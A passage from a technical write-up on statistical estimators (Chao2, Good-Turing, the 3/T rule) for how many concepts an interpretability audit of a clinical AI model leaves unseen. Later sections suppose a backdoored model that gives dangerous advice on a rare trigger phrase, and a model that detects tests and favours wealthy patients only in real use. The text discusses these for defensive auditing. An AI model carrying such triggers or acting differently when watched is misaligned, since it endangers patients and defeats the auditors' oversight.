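| Estimated coverage | 98.0% | 99.0% |
| Chao2 minimum for unseen classes | 60 | 15 |
| 95% lower limit | 31 | 6 |

Chao2 squares the number of uniques, so halving that number divides the estimated minimum of unseen concepts by four. If only 20 concepts remained unseen, the auditors' published lower limit of 31 would be too high.

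#### A correction from microbiology

Microbiologists have the same problem with copying errors in DNA surveys. Chiu and Chao (2016), in *Estimating and comparing microbial diversity in the presence of sequencing errors*, discard the observed number of singletons and estimate it from species seen two, three and four times, which errors rarely produce. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality that gives a minimum for unseen classes also gives one for uniques:

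$$E[Q_1] \ge \frac{2(T-2)}{3(T-1)}\,\frac{E[Q_2]^2}{E[Q_3]}$$

They then use Good-Turing frequencies to estimate how far this falls short and add the difference. In the notation for documents, the result for large $T$ is

$$\hat{Q}_1 = \frac{4Q_2^2}{3Q_3} - \frac{Q_2Q_3}{2Q_4}$$

In a sample of viral DNA from pig faeces, the correction cut the number of singletons from 8,025 to 2,831 and the estimated minimum number of types from 62,057 to 10,261. Two other methods gave estimates of 1,990 and 846,113 for the same sample, so the choice of correction can matter more than the sampling error.

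In the audit with 30 false uniques, suppose 20 classes appear in exactly three documents and 10 in exactly four. The formula gives $60-30=30$ uniques, which is correct. But if the counts vary independently with Poisson errors, the estimate has a standard deviation of about 28, which makes it nearly useless for an audit of this size. *A shortcut to sample coverage standardization in metabarcoding data provides new insights* applies the correction to insect surveys, but modifies it because sparse data could produce negative results.

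The correction can also remove real uniques. The second invented population has 134 fairly rare classes and 4,000 extremely rare ones. On average it produces 60 uniques, all real, plus 30 classes in two documents, 30 in three and 22.5 in four. The formula estimates only 20 uniques. It discards the other 40 because they come from the extremely rare classes, which almost never appear twice and so barely affect the other counts. The Chao2 minimum then falls from 60 to about 7, even though almost 4,000 classes remain unseen.

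#### Checking the uniques directly

Chiu and Chao suggest watching how the number of singletons changes as the sample grows. Real singletons eventually become rarer as species turn up again, but errors keep producing new ones. If an audit produces 0.03 false uniques per document, $Q_1/T$ will not settle below 0.03 however many documents the auditor reads. A long tail of real but very rare concepts can also keep the number of uniques rising for a long time, so a rising count suggests error but doesn't prove it.

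The auditor can do better by examining every unique, which is practical when there are only 60. They can test the concept on reworded versions of its document and check how close its latent came to firing in other documents. A latent that narrowly missed the threshold in 50 of them probably doesn't represent a rare concept.

Throwing out all uniques as noise would be worse than keeping them, because Chao2 always estimates that nothing remains unseen when the record has no uniques. *Key features and guidelines for the application of microbial alpha diversity metrics* notes that DADA2, a common DNA-processing program, removes singletons, while another, Deblur, keeps them.

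### Documents that are too alike or too different

If the auditor counted tokens instead of documents, a concept from a single consultation would usually appear on several tokens and so seldom count as a unique, and the estimate of unseen concepts would fall towards zero. Near-duplicate documents, such as prompts written from one template, also lower the estimate, but by less.

Chao and Colwell report that the minimum remains valid for many kinds of clustered data. To see why, suppose equally rare concepts each turn up in an average of $\lambda$ groups of near-identical documents, with the number of groups following a Poisson distribution. A share $q_1$ of the groups contain one document and a share $q_2$ contain two. Working out the chances that a concept appears in no document, one document or two gives

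$$\frac{E[Q_1]^2}{2E[Q_2]} = E[Q_0]\,\frac{\lambda q_1^2}{\lambda q_1^2+2q_2}$$

The fraction can't exceed 1, so near-copies lower the minimum without making it false.

In the first invented population, each of 163 rare classes appears in one prompt per thousand, so 1,000 prompts miss about 60 of them. Suppose a fifth of the prompts also come with a near-copy, making 1,200 documents. The auditor would expect 48 uniques and 31 duplicates, and the estimated minimum number of missed classes would fall to 37. The estimated missing mass would fall from 0.06 to 0.04, so estimated coverage would be too high. Merging each prompt with its near-copy into one sampling unit restores the original counts.

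Choosing documents to differ from one another is more dangerous for the minimum. Test sets often have one prompt per topic so that they cover as many topics as possible. If a model had 60 rare concepts, each tied to a different topic, and the test set included each of those topics once, the auditor would find all 60 concepts, each in a single document. With 60 uniques and no duplicates, Chao2 would estimate about 1,768 unseen concepts when there are none. An auditor can still use such a test set to look for problems, but the estimators need documents drawn at random.

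### Features that occur together

The Bernoulli product model assumes that features appear independently, but real features are often related. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* extracted 114,762 parent-child pairs from one dictionary, including a chain from music to jazz to John Coltrane. A document about Coltrane will usually contain all three features.

Dependence between features doesn't bias the missing mass, the Chao2 minimum or the Good-Toulmin forecast, because all three are based on expected counts. The margins of error do assume independence. Ayed and colleagues get their error bound by adding the variances of separate features, which is correct only if the features are uncorrelated, and the formula for the Chao2 interval also assumes independence.

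If the rare concepts always appear in families of five, the 60 uniques come from 12 documents, and the variance of the Chao2 estimate is five times as large. The estimated minimum number of missed concepts is still 60, but its 95% lower limit falls from 31 to about 16.

The auditor can correct the margin for the missing mass by using documents instead of features. If document $j$ contains $u_j$ of the uniques, the standard deviation of $Q_1/T$ is roughly

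$$\frac{\sqrt{\sum_j u_j^2}}{T}$$

This gives 0.008 if the 60 uniques come from 60 documents, 0.017 if they come from 12, and 0.06 if they all come from one. For the Chao2 minimum, the auditor can recalculate the estimate with a different twentieth of the documents left out each time, then calculate a margin of error from the spread of the results.

### Rare triggers and different documents

Suppose someone has trained the clinics' model to give dangerous advice whenever a consultation contains a particular phrase, and the phrase appears in one consultation in a million. The chance that a random audit of 1,000 consultations includes it is

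$$1-(1-10^{-6})^{1000} \approx 0.001$$

About 999 in 1,000 audits of a model with the trigger would produce the same records as an audit of a model without it. No estimator can use those records to tell the two models apart, for the same reason that none can put an upper limit on the number of unseen classes.

#### What a clean sample excludes

A clean sample still rules out common problems. If a concept appears in a share $p$ of documents, the chance that $T$ independent documents all lack it is $(1-p)^T$. Setting this equal to 5% gives

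$$p \approx \frac{\ln 20}{T} \approx \frac{3}{T}$$

Under the 3/T rule, if a concept doesn't appear in 1,000 documents, the auditor can be 95% confident that it appears in fewer than 0.3% of documents drawn the same way. In a year with a million consultations, that could still mean up to 3,000 cases. Ruling out a frequency of one in a million would take three million documents without the concept.

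The 3/T rule applies to one concept named in advance. The bound from Colombi and colleagues, which covers all unseen classes at once, was about 0.9% for the same 1,000 documents. The 3/T rule also assumes that the auditor's method records the concept whenever it appears. If the method records it only 60% of the time, the limit rises to $3/(0.6\,T)$, or 0.5%. If the method can never record the concept, its absence from the sample is no evidence that it is rare.

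#### When the mix of documents differs

An auditor can correct for a known difference between the sample and real use by weighting documents. The estimate $Q_1/T$ is the average number of uniques per document, so the weighted version is

$$\hat{M}_{\text{use}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_j w_j u_j$$

where $w_j$ is how common document $j$'s type is in real use divided by how common it is in the sample. This is the earlier leave-one-out average with weights added. Suppose 900 of the consultations are with adults and 100 with children, each group supplies 30 of the 60 uniques, and the model will see equal numbers of both. The weights are 0.56 for adults and 5 for children. The estimated missing mass is then 0.17 new classes per document, almost three times the unweighted figure.

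Weighting fails if a type of document is missing from the sample. If the audit includes no consultations with children, there are no uniques from them to weight, and the auditor needs to add some. A secret trigger phrase is an extreme case, because the auditor doesn't know which documents to add. Finding the phrase requires a targeted search, such as looking for inputs that strongly activate a suspicious latent.

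#### Models that recognise tests

A model may also behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. The audit documents could then cover the same topics as real consultations and still produce different activations. If the clinics' model favours wealthy patients only when it classifies a consultation as real, the concept behind that behaviour has zero probability of appearing in an obvious test, and a larger audit of the same kind wouldn't find it.

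If the model recognises that it is being tested, this could raise or lower the estimates. The model may use extra concepts during a test, including the concept of being tested, and these would add classes that rarely occur in real use.

The best remedy is to record activations while the model handles real consultations, if the clinics can do so without violating patients' privacy. The next best is to replay real consultations, provided nothing in the set-up reveals the audit to the model. An auditor who finds a latent that represents being tested can also suppress it and repeat the count. If new concepts then appeared, the auditor would have reason to distrust the first audit. Finding none would be weaker evidence that the first audit was sound, because the dictionary may have missed other ways the model recognises a test.

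### Concepts that are unequally rare

Chao2 is nearly exact only when the unseen concepts are about as common as the uniques. Model features probably don't meet this condition, because frequencies in language tend to have long tails. Suppose a model has 10,000 concepts, and the $n$th most common appears in a share $0.1/n$ of documents. A sample of 1,000 documents would contain about 404 uniques and 50 duplicates. The Chao2 minimum would be about 1,650 unseen concepts, but the true number would be about 9,500. The minimum would be so low because the unseen concepts would be much rarer than the uniques, appearing on average in one document in 23,500 rather than one in 4,100.

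The counts can reveal some of this unevenness. Chao and Colwell give a Good-Turing estimate of how common the classes seen in exactly $r$ documents really are:

$$\hat{p}_r \approx \frac{(r+1)\,Q_{r+1}}{(T-r)\,Q_r}$$

If all the rare concepts were equally common, this value would be about the same for $r=1$, 2 and 3. In the long-tailed example, it rises from 0.025% to 0.1% and then 0.2%. A rise like this suggests that the unseen concepts are rarer still and that the true number is well above the minimum. A flat pattern is less informative, because very rare concepts may not have affected any of the counts. The estimates are also noisy when few classes appear in three or four documents.

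Unequal frequencies make the minimum less informative but don't make it false. The table compares this with the other failures.

| Failure | Chao2 minimum | Estimated coverage |
|---|---|---|
| One concept split into several latents | Can be too high | Usually too low |
| Several concepts merged into one class | Valid but low | Usually too high |
| False uniques | Can be too high | Too low |
| Near-copies among the documents | Valid but low | Too high |
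| Documents chosen to differ | Can be too high | Too low |
| Features that occur together | Unbiased, but its interval is too narrow | Little affected on average |
| Audit documents unlike real use | Applies only to documents like those in the audit | Can be wrong in either direction |
| Unequally rare concepts | Valid but low | Little affected |

Opposite errors may not cancel out. Suppose 30 of the 60 uniques are false, and near-copies have turned 6 of the 30 real ones into duplicates. The auditor would record 54 uniques and 36 duplicates, which give a minimum of about 40 unseen concepts, while the correct counts give only 15. Removing the near-copies without checking the uniques would make the error worse, raising the minimum to 60.
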